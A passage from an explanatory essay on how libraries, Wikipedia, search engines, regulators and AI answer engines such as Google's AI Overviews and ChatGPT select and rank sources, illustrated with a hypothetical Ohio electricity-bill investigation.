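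The First Amendment restrains governments, so none of this binds an AI company, but the reasoning is still useful. The majority was right that motive is hard to judge, and Asheim would have agreed that refusing to buy a book can be censorship, just as removing one can. Procedure is easier to check than motive. Whatever the Llano commissioners' motives were, an order from officials, prompted by complaints, is not the review that the ALA recommends.

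The argument that readers can go elsewhere is weaker for answer engines than for libraries. A patron who can't find a title in the library's catalog can try a bookstore, but nothing prompts the reader in Ohio to look for the newspaper's investigation.

### How Wikipedia rates sources

Wikipedia's editors judge sources mainly by their reputation for fact-checking and accuracy, a kind of reputation that Asheim's approach leaves out. Under their reliable-sources guideline, sources should also be published. Reliability depends on the claim, so a company's website may be good enough for the name of its chief executive but useless as evidence that its prices are fair. A separate policy requires articles, though not their sources, to be neutral, which means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources.

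Wikipedia's editors also prefer secondary sources, which analyze events or documents, to primary ones. Newsrooms usually prefer the opposite. Wikipedia's preference is sensible because a volunteer may misinterpret a rate filing, and no editor with legal responsibility will check. In the Ohio case, Wikipedia's editors could cite the filing for the size of the increase but would want the newspaper, or some other published analysis, for the cause. They would normally reject the forum thread because anyone can post in it.

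Wikipedia editors kept having the same arguments about the same outlets, so in 2018 they began to collect the results in a public list of "perennial sources", which now covers several hundred. They generally add a source only after two or more significant discussions of it, or one formal consultation. Absence from the list is not a judgment of quality, and most local newspapers are absent because editors have not argued about them enough.

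Wikipedia's highest rating for sources is "generally reliable", which the Associated Press and the BBC have. The next rating covers sources that editors have not agreed on or that need extra care. "Generally unreliable" means that editors should normally look for a better source. Editors reserve "deprecated" for sources whose use they want to discourage almost entirely, and the software may warn anyone who tries to add one. Some sites are also on a blacklist, used mainly against spam and other abuse, that stops people from saving links to them.

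Wikipedia editors can give one outlet several ratings. By 2025 they rated Fox News generally reliable on most subjects but generally unreliable on politics and science. An answer engine that gave each website a single score would lose this information.

Anyone can raise a source for discussion on a public noticeboard. For a formal decision, editors open a "request for comment", which typically runs for about a month and often offers four options matching the ratings, from generally reliable to deprecated. An experienced editor who took no part then summarizes the outcome, and is supposed to judge the arguments by Wikipedia's policies rather than count votes. Editors who think the summary is wrong can ask for a review, and anyone with new evidence can start another discussion.

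Wikipedia's ratings of sources change when the sources' conduct changes. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors decided to phase out archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages, after finding that it had altered some copies and used its visitors' browsers to attack a blogger's website. Wikipedia had hundreds of thousands of links to the site. An archive that alters its copies is useless as evidence, and the decision had nothing to do with left-wing or right-wing politics.

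### The Daily Mail decision

The best-known rating is that of the Daily Mail, a British tabloid. In February 2017, after a discussion among several dozen editors, Wikipedia generally prohibited its use as a source. The summary of the discussion cited the paper's reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. Editors confirmed the decision in a second discussion that ended in 2019. Under the current list, old issues may be useful in historical contexts.

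The Mail called the decision a politically motivated attempt to stifle the free press. It pointed out that few people had taken part and that the UK's press regulator had upheld few complaints against it. Both points have some merit. Supporters of the ban relied mostly on examples and on the paper's reputation. They did not compare the error rate in a random sample of its stories with those of other newspapers, so the discussion could not establish how much worse the Mail was. Upheld complaints are also a poor measure, because most errors never reach a regulator.

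Wikipedia's ban on the Daily Mail is easier to defend for an encyclopedia than for an answer engine. If the Mail reports something important and true, another outlet will usually confirm it before long, and Wikipedia can wait until then. Readers often ask answer engines about today's news, and if the Mail has the only interview with a witness, a blanket ban would hide it from them. It would be more useful to include the interview, name the Mail as the source and state that nobody else has confirmed it, although a company might reasonably exclude a site that often invents its stories.

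### Does the list lean left?

Conservative critics say the ratings punish right-wing outlets for their politics. In early 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative US group, compared the list with ratings from AllSides, which places outlets on a scale from left to right. The center reported that editors rated most of the left-leaning outlets generally reliable and none of the right-leaning ones. In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, and cited the list as evidence of ideological bias.

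The count shows that the ratings differ but not why, and the difference would be evidence of bias only if the outlets were equally accurate. The result also depends on which outlets are classed as right-leaning. AllSides puts the Wall Street Journal's news pages in the center. Wikipedia's editors rate the Journal generally reliable, along with The Times of London and The Economist, neither of which is left-wing.

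In *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2024), Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza used a dataset of about 30 million citations and found that Wikipedia's choice of news sources had a moderate but systematic liberal lean. The lean remained after they controlled for ratings of the outlets' factual reliability, which is hard to explain if editors care only about accuracy. But the study measured which outlets editors cite, and that depends on what is free to read and what editors know about, as well as on Wikipedia's source list. The reliability ratings also came from a private website whose judgments people can dispute.

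Wikipedia's defenders reply that the ratings are about accuracy and that editors also apply them to the left. Editors have deprecated Occupy Democrats, a left-wing US site, and The Grayzone, which is strongly critical of US foreign policy. Research outside Wikipedia suggests that even fair rules could produce an uneven result. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2024) found in *Nature* that conservative Twitter users shared more links to low-quality news sites than liberal users did, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or Republicans alone, judged the quality. The study examined what people shared, so it cannot show that any particular Wikipedia rating is correct.

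The accusation of bias also comes from outside the American right. In 2024 Wikipedia editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and Jewish organizations protested. In August 2025 two Republican leaders of the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into organized attempts to slip anti-Israel content into articles.

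The list probably has some political lean, though how much is unclear, since the volunteers who make it are not representative of the public. Measuring the lean would require an error audit, in which researchers take random stories from outlets with different politics, hide the outlets' names where possible, and have mixed panels check the facts. Until someone does this, an AI company that copied the ratings would also copy whatever lean they contain. Any lean would compound, because Wikipedia measures a view's prominence by its coverage in reliable sources, so excluding an outlet also reduces the weight of the views it represents.

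Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and became a strong critic of it, proposed in September 2025 that it abolish its source blacklists, let editors cite any relevant outlet and have them acknowledge how different groups regard that outlet. In effect, editors would decide what to disclose about a source instead of whether to allow it. This would work reasonably well for partisan commentary but badly for invented facts, because a warning label does not make a false claim useful.

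Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, suggests what kinds of sources looser rules can admit. In *What did Elon change?*, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis (2025) compared the two and found that Grokipedia much more often cited sources that Wikipedia's editors distrust. Judging sources by Wikipedia's own list favors Wikipedia, but Grokipedia's sources included Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and few people of any party would defend citing it.

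Public debate has also made Wikipedia's editors targets. In January 2025 The Forward, a Jewish news outlet, reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to identify editors it accused of antisemitism. Sanger wants the most powerful editors to reveal their names because he thinks people with so much influence should be accountable. The ALA recommends anonymity for members of a reconsideration committee so that they can deliberate objectively. For decisions about sources, publishing the reasons is probably more important than naming the people who decided, because readers can test a reason without knowing who gave it.

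### Published criteria and a route of appeal

A newspaper that Wikipedia's editors have deprecated can read the decision, follow the links to the arguments and ask for a new discussion. A patron whose library removes a book can ask which criterion it failed and appeal to the board. The Ohio newspaper, by contrast, can read Google's explanation of how to become eligible for AI features and its guidelines for people who rate search results, but it can't learn from either why an answer engine left out its investigation. AI companies mostly offer no one to ask.

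Companies that run answer engines could publish lists of blocked or preferred sites with reasons, as Wikipedia does, without revealing how they score individual pages. These lists are shorter than page rankings and change less often. Commercial raters such as NewsGuard already publish criteria for judging whole sites. The objections to openness apply mainly to ranking, where detailed criteria help spammers and no company could hear an appeal for every page that missed the top five.

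An appeal could borrow from the library procedure. The company would review a fair sample of the publisher's work, not just one bad article, and would normally keep the site available until it had decided. It would give written reasons and hear from readers who want the source as well as those who don't. Sites that spread malware or impersonate a newspaper would be exceptions, because they should not stay available during a month-long review.

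Neither libraries nor Wikipedia have a perfect way to make the final decision. In Llano County, the officials who oversaw the library had ordered the books removed themselves, so an appeal to them would have been pointless. On Wikipedia, the outcome depends partly on which volunteers take part. An AI company would be judging complaints about its own product, often from publishers it has contracts or lawsuits with. That is a good reason to let someone outside the company make the final decision.

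## Search ranking and the dispute over neutrality

For more than 20 years, website owners have asked courts and regulators to review search rankings. Their complaints are relevant to answer engines because some of these engines, including Google's AI Overviews, rely on ordinary search rankings. The complaints also prompted philosophers and lawyers to explain what a fair ranking would be.

### Popularity as a sign of authority

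Early search engines relied heavily on matching words, so a site owner could raise a page's ranking by repeating a popular term. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who founded Google, described PageRank, a method that scores a page by the links to it. They treated links much as academics treat citations. People tend to link to pages they find useful, and a link from an important page should count for more than one from an obscure page.

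A page's PageRank is the share of time that a reader moving around the web at random would spend on it. On each page, the reader follows one of its links 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to any page on the web.

Suppose the web has only three pages: the Ohio regulator's, the utility's and the newspaper's investigation. The newspaper links to the other two because it used them as sources. The regulator and the utility link to each other, and neither links to the newspaper. The random jumps give each page 0.15 ÷ 3, or 0.05. The newspaper gets nothing more, so its score is 0.05. It passes half of that to each of the other pages, and the utility passes its whole score to the regulator:

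Regulator = 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.475 + 0.025) = 0.475

The utility's page has the same score as the regulator's because their links mirror each other. The newspaper did all the investigating but has about a tenth of that score.

If the regulator adds a link to the newspaper, it splits its score between two pages. The new scores are about 0.43 for the regulator, 0.33 for the utility and 0.23 for the newspaper. The newspaper's score has more than quadrupled, although its investigation is unchanged.

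Links to a page are evidence of its quality when many people add them independently. But a critic who links to a page that makes a false claim also raises that page's score, people buy and sell links, and pages near the top of the results attract more links because more people see them. Google still uses PageRank, alongside many other signals.

### Google's instructions to its raters

Google pays raters to judge its search results. Their instructions, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), run to more than 180 pages. Raters score a page's quality, meaning how well it achieves its purpose, and separately score how well a result meets the searcher's needs.

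Raters judge quality by experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, which Google shortens to E-E-A-T. Experience is first-hand or life experience of the topic, expertise is the necessary knowledge or skill, and authoritativeness is being known as a "go-to source". Trust, the extent to which a page is "accurate, honest, safe, and reliable", matters most. Google gives the example of a financial scam, which is untrustworthy even if the scammer is an expert. Google also tells raters to be wary of conflicts of interest, such as a manufacturer reviewing its own product.

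By these definitions, someone who posts real electricity bills in a forum has experience, and the regulator is authoritative about the rates it approved. The utility has expertise but a conflict of interest in explaining the increase. A small newspaper may have little reputation online, and Google tells raters not to count that for or against a small site.

Google's raters often have to rely on other people's judgments. Google suggests that they look for news articles, prizes and expert recommendations, and one of its sample searches is limited to Wikipedia. A rater who follows this advice may adopt the views of Wikipedia's editors without checking any facts independently.

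Google applies a stricter standard to "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which are those that could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Raters ask whether a careful person would consult experts to prevent harm, and whether even small inaccuracies could be dangerous. When to go to the emergency room is clearly such a topic, how often to replace a toothbrush might be, and how often to wash jeans is not. Ohio's electricity bills probably fall in between, since rates are a civic issue but a slightly wrong explanation is unlikely to hurt anyone.

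Personal experience can still be valuable on a health topic. A respectful forum discussion about coping with liver cancer treatment can rate highly, but Google wants experts to explain the treatment options and life expectancies.

Google often shows raters two sets of results, one from the current system and one from a proposed change, and uses their scores to measure whether the change helps. It also uses the ratings as examples of good and bad results to improve its software. No single score moves a page up or down. The guidelines therefore describe what Google wants its systems to achieve, and a publisher cannot calculate a rank from them. In September 2025 Google added examples of AI Overviews to the guidelines, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, so raters now assess written answers too.

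### YouTube in health answers

Google holds health content to a strict standard, so health answers are a good place to compare that standard with what AI Overviews cite. SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing tools, ran 50,807 German-language health queries from Berlin in December 2025. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) reported that YouTube was the most cited source, with 4.43% of the 465,823 citations. NDR, a public broadcaster, had 3.04%, and MSD Manuals, a medical reference work, had 2.08%. YouTube came 11th in the ordinary search results for the same queries.

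SE Ranking also sorted the cited sites by the kind of organization that runs them. About 34% of citations went to a "more reliable" group that included hospitals, health insurers, medical charities, journals and governments. The rest went to sites that the company thought lacked strong medical safeguards.

Google replied that AI Overviews favor high-quality material from reputable sources in any format, and that health authorities and licensed professionals publish on YouTube, according to eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*. The study partly supports this, since 24 of the 25 most-cited videos came from medical channels, but those 25 made up less than 1% of all the YouTube links.

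Google is right that the categories are crude. YouTube hosts many publishers, so comparing it with a single hospital's website is misleading, and the more reliable group as a whole had nearly eight times YouTube's share. Google's raters consider who created the content, but SE Ranking judged the site, so its study would count a university hospital's lecture as less reliable simply because the hospital had posted it on YouTube.

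The study's figure for German government institutions, 0.39%, also can't include what Deda calls the government's official health portal, because Deda's other numbers imply that this portal alone had about 1.25% of citations. The researchers presumably counted it under another heading, so official information was less rare than the 0.39% suggests.

None of this shows that the other videos meet Google's standard. YouTube is also prominent outside Germany. In *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google's AI overviews*, a peer-reviewed audit of 900 US health queries, Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026) found that YouTube was the second most cited source in the overviews, while the ordinary rankings favored clinical authorities.

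Citation counts cannot show whether the medical advice was wrong. Experts who separately reviewed some AI Overviews for the Guardian found dangerous errors, including advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Google said many of the newspaper's examples lacked context, but it removed some of the summaries, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site*. A better test would have doctors review a random sample of cited videos and the sentences they are supposed to support.

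Google owns YouTube, so it might also be favoring its own service, but the German figures alone don't show whether it is. In the study by Amani and colleagues, YouTube also dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, and Google owns neither product. Ownership is therefore not needed to explain heavy use of YouTube, although it could add to it.

### Can a ranking be neutral?

In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically favored popular sites and those with money or technical skill, which could more easily get into the index and rank well. By one estimate, no engine at the time had indexed more than 16% of the web. Introna and Nissenbaum called such favoritism bias even when nobody intended it, because the web's value as a public good depended on people being able to find a wide range of voices.

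They doubted that competition would solve the problem, since users rarely know what a search has left out and so have no reason to switch. They wanted companies to disclose their indexing and ranking rules in terms ordinary users could understand, and wanted public support for more inclusive search tools. They accepted that disclosure might help spammers, but thought informed users would be harder to exploit.

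Their complaint applies even more strongly to a product that writes one answer, because its readers see fewer sources, but their remedy is harder to apply. A company can publish the list of sites it blocks and the instructions it gives its model, but nobody wrote down the rule that determines how much space the model gives each page. The company could still list the pages that the model retrieved and did not cite, so that the reader in Ohio would at least know the newspaper's investigation exists.

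Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale were more worried about deliberate manipulation, such as a search company pushing a particular site far down its results. In *Federal Search Commission?* (2008), they argued that neither competition nor personalized results would reliably prevent this, because users can't see it. They accepted that publishing a ranking formula would expose trade secrets, but saw no reason a public body couldn't examine it in confidence.

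Confidential inspection suits answer engines well. An inspector with access to the logs could see whether the newspaper was on a block list or whether someone had lowered its rank. A preference the model picked up in training, without anyone ordering it, would be harder to detect. The inspector could test for one by giving the model the same article many times under different publishers' names and measuring how often it cited each version. The repetition is necessary because citations vary by chance.

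In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), the law professor James Grimmelmann examined eight principles that might define search neutrality, including equality, objectivity and transparency, and found that none worked as a general rule. A search engine can't treat all pages equally, because its purpose is to rank them. It can't be objective about relevance either, because two people who type the same words may want different things. Protecting a website's traffic may also hurt users, since one site can only move up if another moves down.

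James Grimmelmann thought that ordinary rules on competition and privacy still applied to search companies. His *Speech Engines* (2014) compares a search engine to an adviser that owes its users loyalty and honesty, though not one correct ranking. On this view, a company does wrong if it recommends a page that it doesn't believe is best for them.

Grimmelmann's main point holds for answers too, since there is no neutral way to write one paragraph about Ohio's electricity bills. But an answer makes claims that can be false, so it can be judged for accuracy in a way that a list of links mostly can't. If an answer attributes the whole increase in bills to repairs and the evidence shows otherwise, it is wrong whatever the reader wanted.

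Bracha and Pasquale's proposal also withstands his criticism, because an inspector can recognize an improper reason for a ranking, such as a publisher's lawsuit against the AI company, without knowing the correct ranking. An adviser who acted on such a reason would also fail Grimmelmann's test of loyalty. It is therefore sensible to demand that companies choose sources for reasons that serve the reader, a much narrower requirement than neutrality.

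### Rankings as protected speech

Even a sensible demand for neutrality may be unenforceable in the United States if ranking is a form of speech. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a lawsuit against Google by SearchKing, a company whose PageRank Google had lowered. The court held that the scores were opinions protected by the First Amendment. Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk developed this view in *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (2012), a paper that Google commissioned.

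Volokh and Falk compared a search company to a newspaper editor who decides which stories to run and where to put them. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a politician's reply, and Volokh and Falk argued that a government likewise cannot dictate the order of search results. They thought this was true even though software does the sorting, because people write the software to carry out their judgments about what users will find valuable.

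The argument that search engines, like editors, have a right to choose what they show protects choices that many people would dislike. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a case against Baidu, a Chinese search company, by activists who said it had hidden their writing about democracy in China. The judge held that Baidu had this right.

Bracha and Pasquale had already disputed the comparison, arguing that users treat a search engine mainly as a tool for finding other people's speech. The Supreme Court has not fully settled the matter. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it held that a social media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts under its own content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether the same would be true if a company left those judgments to an AI tool. In May 2025, at an early stage of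 a case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

An answer engine resembles a newspaper more closely than a list of links does, because it writes the text as well as choosing the sources. But newspapers are liable for what they print. On June 12, 2026, a court in Munich ruled that Google could be directly liable for false AI Overviews because a summary is distinct content attributable to the company (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Google had argued that it merely aggregated other people's information and asserted nothing itself (PPC Land, *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*). That argument is hard to reconcile with the paper Google commissioned in 2012, although the two concern different products and legal systems.

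German authorities disagree on how to classify AI search. A Berlin court treated AI Overviews as a new format for search results and held that Google had no decisive influence over the content, according to Developments Today's *A German court draws a narrower line around AI search liability*. The country's media regulators came closer to Munich's view and classified AI search engines as content providers, according to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*. Companies that want an editor's freedom to choose sources should also accept an editor's responsibility for the text. None of these decisions settles which sources an engine should choose.

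### European competition law

European regulators have mostly asked the narrower question of whether a dominant search company may favor its own services. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its price-comparison service at the top of the results while its ranking software pushed rivals down. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page. The decision covered 13 countries.

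The EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024, ending Google's challenge. The judges noted that favoring one's own product is unlawful only in some circumstances. Rivals have also sought damages. Idealo, a German price-comparison company, sued in 2019 for about €500 million and won the largest competition award ever made by a German court, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Google Shopping v Idealo*. The case concerned shopping results, so anyone applying it to AI answers would have to prove dominance and harm to competition again.

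The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has bound Google since March 2024, removes much of that burden. It applies to very large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers", a term communication scholars use more broadly. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services more favorably than similar services from other companies. On July 23, 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule and gave it 60 days to comply (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

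PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* summarizes the test. The Commission asks whether Google offers a service distinct from search, whether other companies offer similar ones, and whether Google gives its own service more prominence. It does not have to prove that anyone suffered harm. Google failed the test for nine services, including flights, hotels, translation and games.

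On September 8, Google introduced a new layout in Europe that put one specialized search engine at the top and two more below it. The company called this the biggest drop in quality in its search engine's history. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that nobody can verify the claim because all the figures come from Google. Critics complained that too little had changed. On September 26, five days after the deadline, a campaign group found Google's own travel ads still at the top of a search about Brussels, according to *Google Self-Preferencing* (Januschewsky, 2026).

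As of December 2026, the ban on self-preferencing is in force, but how it applies to AI answers remains unsettled. The July decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature, and the Commission left both to further talks. A Frankfurt court has rejected one attempt, by plastic surgeons, to extend the ban to AI summaries. It held that the summaries are search results, not a separate product that Google could favor, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*.

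The Commission's reasoning could still matter for some AI answers. It decided that Google's sports panel was a separate service partly because Google filled it mostly with data licensed from selected partners instead of searching the whole web. An answer that relied mainly on publishers with licensing deals might also count as a separate service. The Commission also held that Google does not treat rivals equally if it requires them, without justification, to become its business partners to get equal prominence. But the act binds only designated companies, and even a strict reading would not settle whether Google should prefer a newspaper or a utility when it owns neither.

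### The UK's fair-ranking rule

The UK's rule goes further and mentions AI answers explicitly. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated June 17, 2026, requires Google to rank ordinary, unpaid results, including those within AI Overviews and AI Mode, by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". The rule takes effect on December 17, 2026.

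Google must not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has a contract with it, has opted out of its AI features or has exercised legal rights against it. Bracha and Pasquale worried about reasons of this kind, and regulators can forbid them without deciding which page deserves first place. Google must also judge its own services by the criteria it applies to everyone else's, so it would need to be able to show that YouTube's place in health answers comes from those criteria. A new feature can be exempt from this equal-treatment duty for up to six months while Google tests where to place it.

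Some publishers asked the CMA to define "objective" by standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA refused, saying in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the plain meaning was clear enough. Grimmelmann's criticism is strongest here. Excluding advertising status from a ranking is straightforward, but "relevance and quality", which the CMA gives as examples of objective criteria, still depend on someone's judgment.

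Google must explain how it ranks results and give notice of major changes. The notice must be at least 30 business days if publishers could act to limit the effect, and at least 15 for other significant changes that Google can explain. If at least 50 publishers complain about a change within 30 business days of its introduction, Google must report their feedback to the CMA. Publishers can ask Google to reconsider penalties that its staff impose by hand, and those it has manually excluded from its index must have access to another way to settle the dispute.

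The rule clearly covers the links in an AI Overview. It is less clear whether it covers the wording, such as an answer that gives three sentences to the utility's explanation and half a sentence to the newspaper's findings. The rule does not apply to ChatGPT or Perplexity, or to results shown to the reader in Ohio. A British newspaper in the same position could use the dispute procedure if Google had manually removed it from the index, but not if an answer had left it out.

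## ChatGPT's search system: stated rules and observed behaviour

The UK's ranking rule does not apply to ChatGPT, so a newspaper that wants to know how ChatGPT chooses its sources has to rely on OpenAI's public statements and on outsiders who study the product. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the February 2025 edition, OpenAI asked models to describe the significant views on a disputed question, particularly those that reliable sources support, and give each view attention in proportion to its support. This is close to the BBC's due impartiality and Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

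OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can override. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, and to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. An August 18, 2026 update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, a reader in Ohio who asks how much grid repairs have added to electricity bills is assuming that repairs raised bills, which may be false or unsupported.

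These commitments cover only part of source selection. OpenAI says the Spec describes the model, not the entire product, and is often slightly ahead of what the models do. Even if a model weighed every retrieved page fairly, the search system could already have left out the newspaper.

OpenAI publishes less about the search system. Its *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that the company ranks results by "multiple factors" meant to help people find relevant, reliable information, but it does not name the factors or guarantee anyone a place. ChatGPT may rewrite a question, send it to outside search providers, and take account of the user's location and saved memories. The company warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises users to open them. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* says that "any public website can appear in ChatGPT search" and advises publishers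 to let its crawler, OAI-SearchBot, collect their pages, but this rule does not settle how much weight each site gets.

Other companies' public statements also leave most of the choice of sources to their systems, without settling how much weight each source should get. In its April 2026 instructions for the Claude apps, published in *System Prompts*, Anthropic asks Claude to give a fair and accurate overview of the positions in ongoing political debates. That covers how Claude describes opinions, not which websites it trusts. Google publishes its long guidelines for raters, and according to Something Inc., a marketing agency, readers have been able to choose preferred outlets in AI Overviews and AI Mode since May 2026. Perplexity has promised its users high-quality sources without explaining how it identifies them. Microsoft's guidelines for its search engine, Bing, have been more concrete,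 and count clear authorship and references to data as signs of quality.

### How consultants traced the sources

In the summer of 2026, several search consultants tried to fill this gap by reading the data that ChatGPT sends to a user's browser with each answer. They advise companies on how to appear in AI answers, so they have a commercial interest in finding patterns. Their account is a reconstruction, since OpenAI has not documented the system they describe.

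The most detailed of these studies is RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026). RESONEO, a digital-marketing consultancy, captured 1,249 answers in July, with about 88,000 search results, from free and paid accounts in several countries. Its staff chose the prompts and repeated them word for word on different types of account. The repetition makes the study good for comparing versions of ChatGPT, but because staff chose the prompts, the results can't show how often ordinary users see each pattern.

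Until July 21, every search result in the data had a label for the pipeline that delivered it: "labrador", "bright", "oxylabs" or "serp". RESONEO concluded that labrador is OpenAI's own index, and that bright and oxylabs are results scraped (copied by software) from Google's results pages. Bright Data and Oxylabs are companies that sell scraping services. To test whether the results came from Google, RESONEO ran ChatGPT's own queries on Google and Bing. One in three of the addresses labeled bright appeared on Google's first page, compared with one in 20 on Bing's. When a page appeared on Google, its title matched the one in the data character for character nine times out of ten.

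This is fairly strong evidence of scraping, but it doesn't mean that ChatGPT's citations follow Google's rankings. Ahrefs' *ChatGPT May Scrape Google, but the Results Don't Match* reports that citations from ChatGPT's rewritten queries matched only 6.82% of Google's top ten results. Both findings can be true because ChatGPT also uses its own index and the model cites only a fraction of what it receives.

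A web page from OpenAI's index usually reaches the model as an address, a title and about 200 characters of text, or roughly 35 words. The text comes from the top of the page, around the main headline, and is the same whatever the user asked. In one case it was only a table of contents. For the Ohio investigation, those 35 words might include a section label, the headline and the reporter's name before any evidence.

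ChatGPT's model can receive news articles as summaries of about 1,100 characters. RESONEO could not find the wording of these summaries on the web and concluded that a machine had written them. The model therefore gets more information about a news story than about an ordinary page, but possibly none of the newspaper's own sentences. If a summary drops a qualification, the answer probably will too, and the newspaper cannot see the summary to correct it. RESONEO also calculated that ChatGPT cites the original article only about one time in eight.

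ChatGPT can also open a page and read all of it, but it may receive a stored copy. RESONEO demonstrated this with a test page that showed a new random code at each visit. One account asked ChatGPT to read the page. An unconnected account in another country asked 22 minutes later and got the same code, and the server had recorded no second visit. ChatGPT appears to reuse copies for about 30 minutes without checking whether the page has changed. After that, it gives the old copy to one more user and fetches a new one in the background for the next user. Jérôme Salomon, a search specialist at Oncrawl, found copies still in use more than 90 days after OpenAI's software had last visited the page.

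So if the Ohio newspaper corrects a figure in its investigation, the next user to ask about the story may still get the wrong one, possibly weeks later if few people ask. The index can also be out of date. RESONEO obtained 308 Wikipedia results through OpenAI's service for developers, and 209 of them were copies between eight and 90 days old.

Salomon also found stored copies of pages with a "noindex" tag, which tells search engines to leave a page out of their results. OpenAI recommends this tag to publishers who do not want even a title and link to appear in its Atlas browser. His finding does not prove that OpenAI broke its word, because a stored page may never be shown, but publishers could reasonably expect the tag to prevent both storage and display.

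### From 61,332 addresses to 759 opened pages

ChatGPT's source lists for the 1,249 answers had 61,332 entries, counting a page once for each answer that listed it. The model attached 7,616 of these entries to a citation. In 5,032 cases, or 8% of all entries, the page was the lead source, whose name the reader sees first. The model opened 759 pages, or about 1%.

Nearly all of those openings occurred in thinking mode, where the model spends longer on a question. Only paying users had this mode in July, and even there the model opened no page in about seven answers out of ten. *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack*, a Search Engine Land article by RESONEO's co-founder, reports that the model opened no page in 93% of answers in fast mode, which ChatGPT calls Instant. The full study's counts imply a figure above 99%, because only two answers outside paid thinking mode involved an opened page.

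RESONEO found that the model cited 74% of the pages it opened (326 of 440) and 7% of those it retrieved but did not open (4,303 of 57,853). RESONEO excluded openings it had detected only through citations, because including them would have inflated the higher rate.

The gap does not show that opening a page leads to a citation, because the model presumably opens pages that already look useful. The model also opens pages almost entirely in thinking mode, where it retrieves so many that each has only a small chance of being cited. Measuring how much difference reading makes would require opening pages at random. The model opens so few pages that roughly nine in ten of the pages it cited were unopened, so readers rarely benefit from any effect reading has. Similarly, in the research reports that Singha Roy and colleagues examined, models worked mostly from snippets.

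In fast mode, 85% of ChatGPT's citations led to addresses that were not among the search results. Some of these are harmless because they come from maps and product cards, which bring their own links. The rest seem to be homepages of well-known sites that the model reproduced from its training data, but RESONEO could not yet separate the two groups.

ChatGPT also retrieves many pages from sites it rarely cites. It retrieved arXiv, a site where scientists post papers, more than 2,600 times and cited it ten times. In a smaller sample from his own account, described in *How ChatGPT Actually Picks Sources*, the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan found that ChatGPT fetched Reddit pages 278 times and cited 11, and fetched YouTube pages 201 times and cited none. RESONEO believes that ChatGPT uses papers and forum threads to produce its answer and then cites ordinary web pages. That would be a serious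 failure of disclosure, but ChatGPT may have ignored the papers and threads.

ChatGPT lets readers see the pages it retrieved. RESONEO at first believed that most of these pages were invisible, then corrected itself after finding them all in the panel that opens when a reader clicks "Sources". About nine in ten are at the bottom, under "More". A determined reader in Ohio could therefore discover that the newspaper's investigation exists.

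A single citation can also hold several sources, but readers see only one name until they open it. Mohanadasan's *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources* describes a claim whose visible source was a blog post by Cloudflare, an internet company. Underneath it was a report on the same story by the news site The Verge. A newsroom would usually want the independent report to be at least as prominent as the company's account.

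### Free and paid answers

In July, a typical fast answer on a free account involved one query and 11 pages from eight sites, while a typical answer in paid thinking mode involved six queries and 100 pages from 28 sites. For questions about settled facts, free users' results came entirely from OpenAI's index, while 99% of the results in thinking mode came from Google. Google supplied about half of free users' results only when they asked about live events, such as last night's game.

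Free users have since gained a "Think" button, which allows free and paid searches of similar length to be compared. In August, free Think retrieved an average of 35 pages, and paid thinking mode at medium effort retrieved 34. Search Engine Land reported that about 75% of the free results came from OpenAI's index, while about 75% of the paid results came from Google. Most of the remaining free results came from a news feed that RESONEO also traces to Google.

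If the Ohio newspaper's investigation ranks well on Google but OpenAI's crawler has never collected it, a paying reader may well see it, while a reader who asks the same question on a free account gets the utility's page. Both answers have citations, but neither reader can tell from the answer that a different search would have found other evidence.

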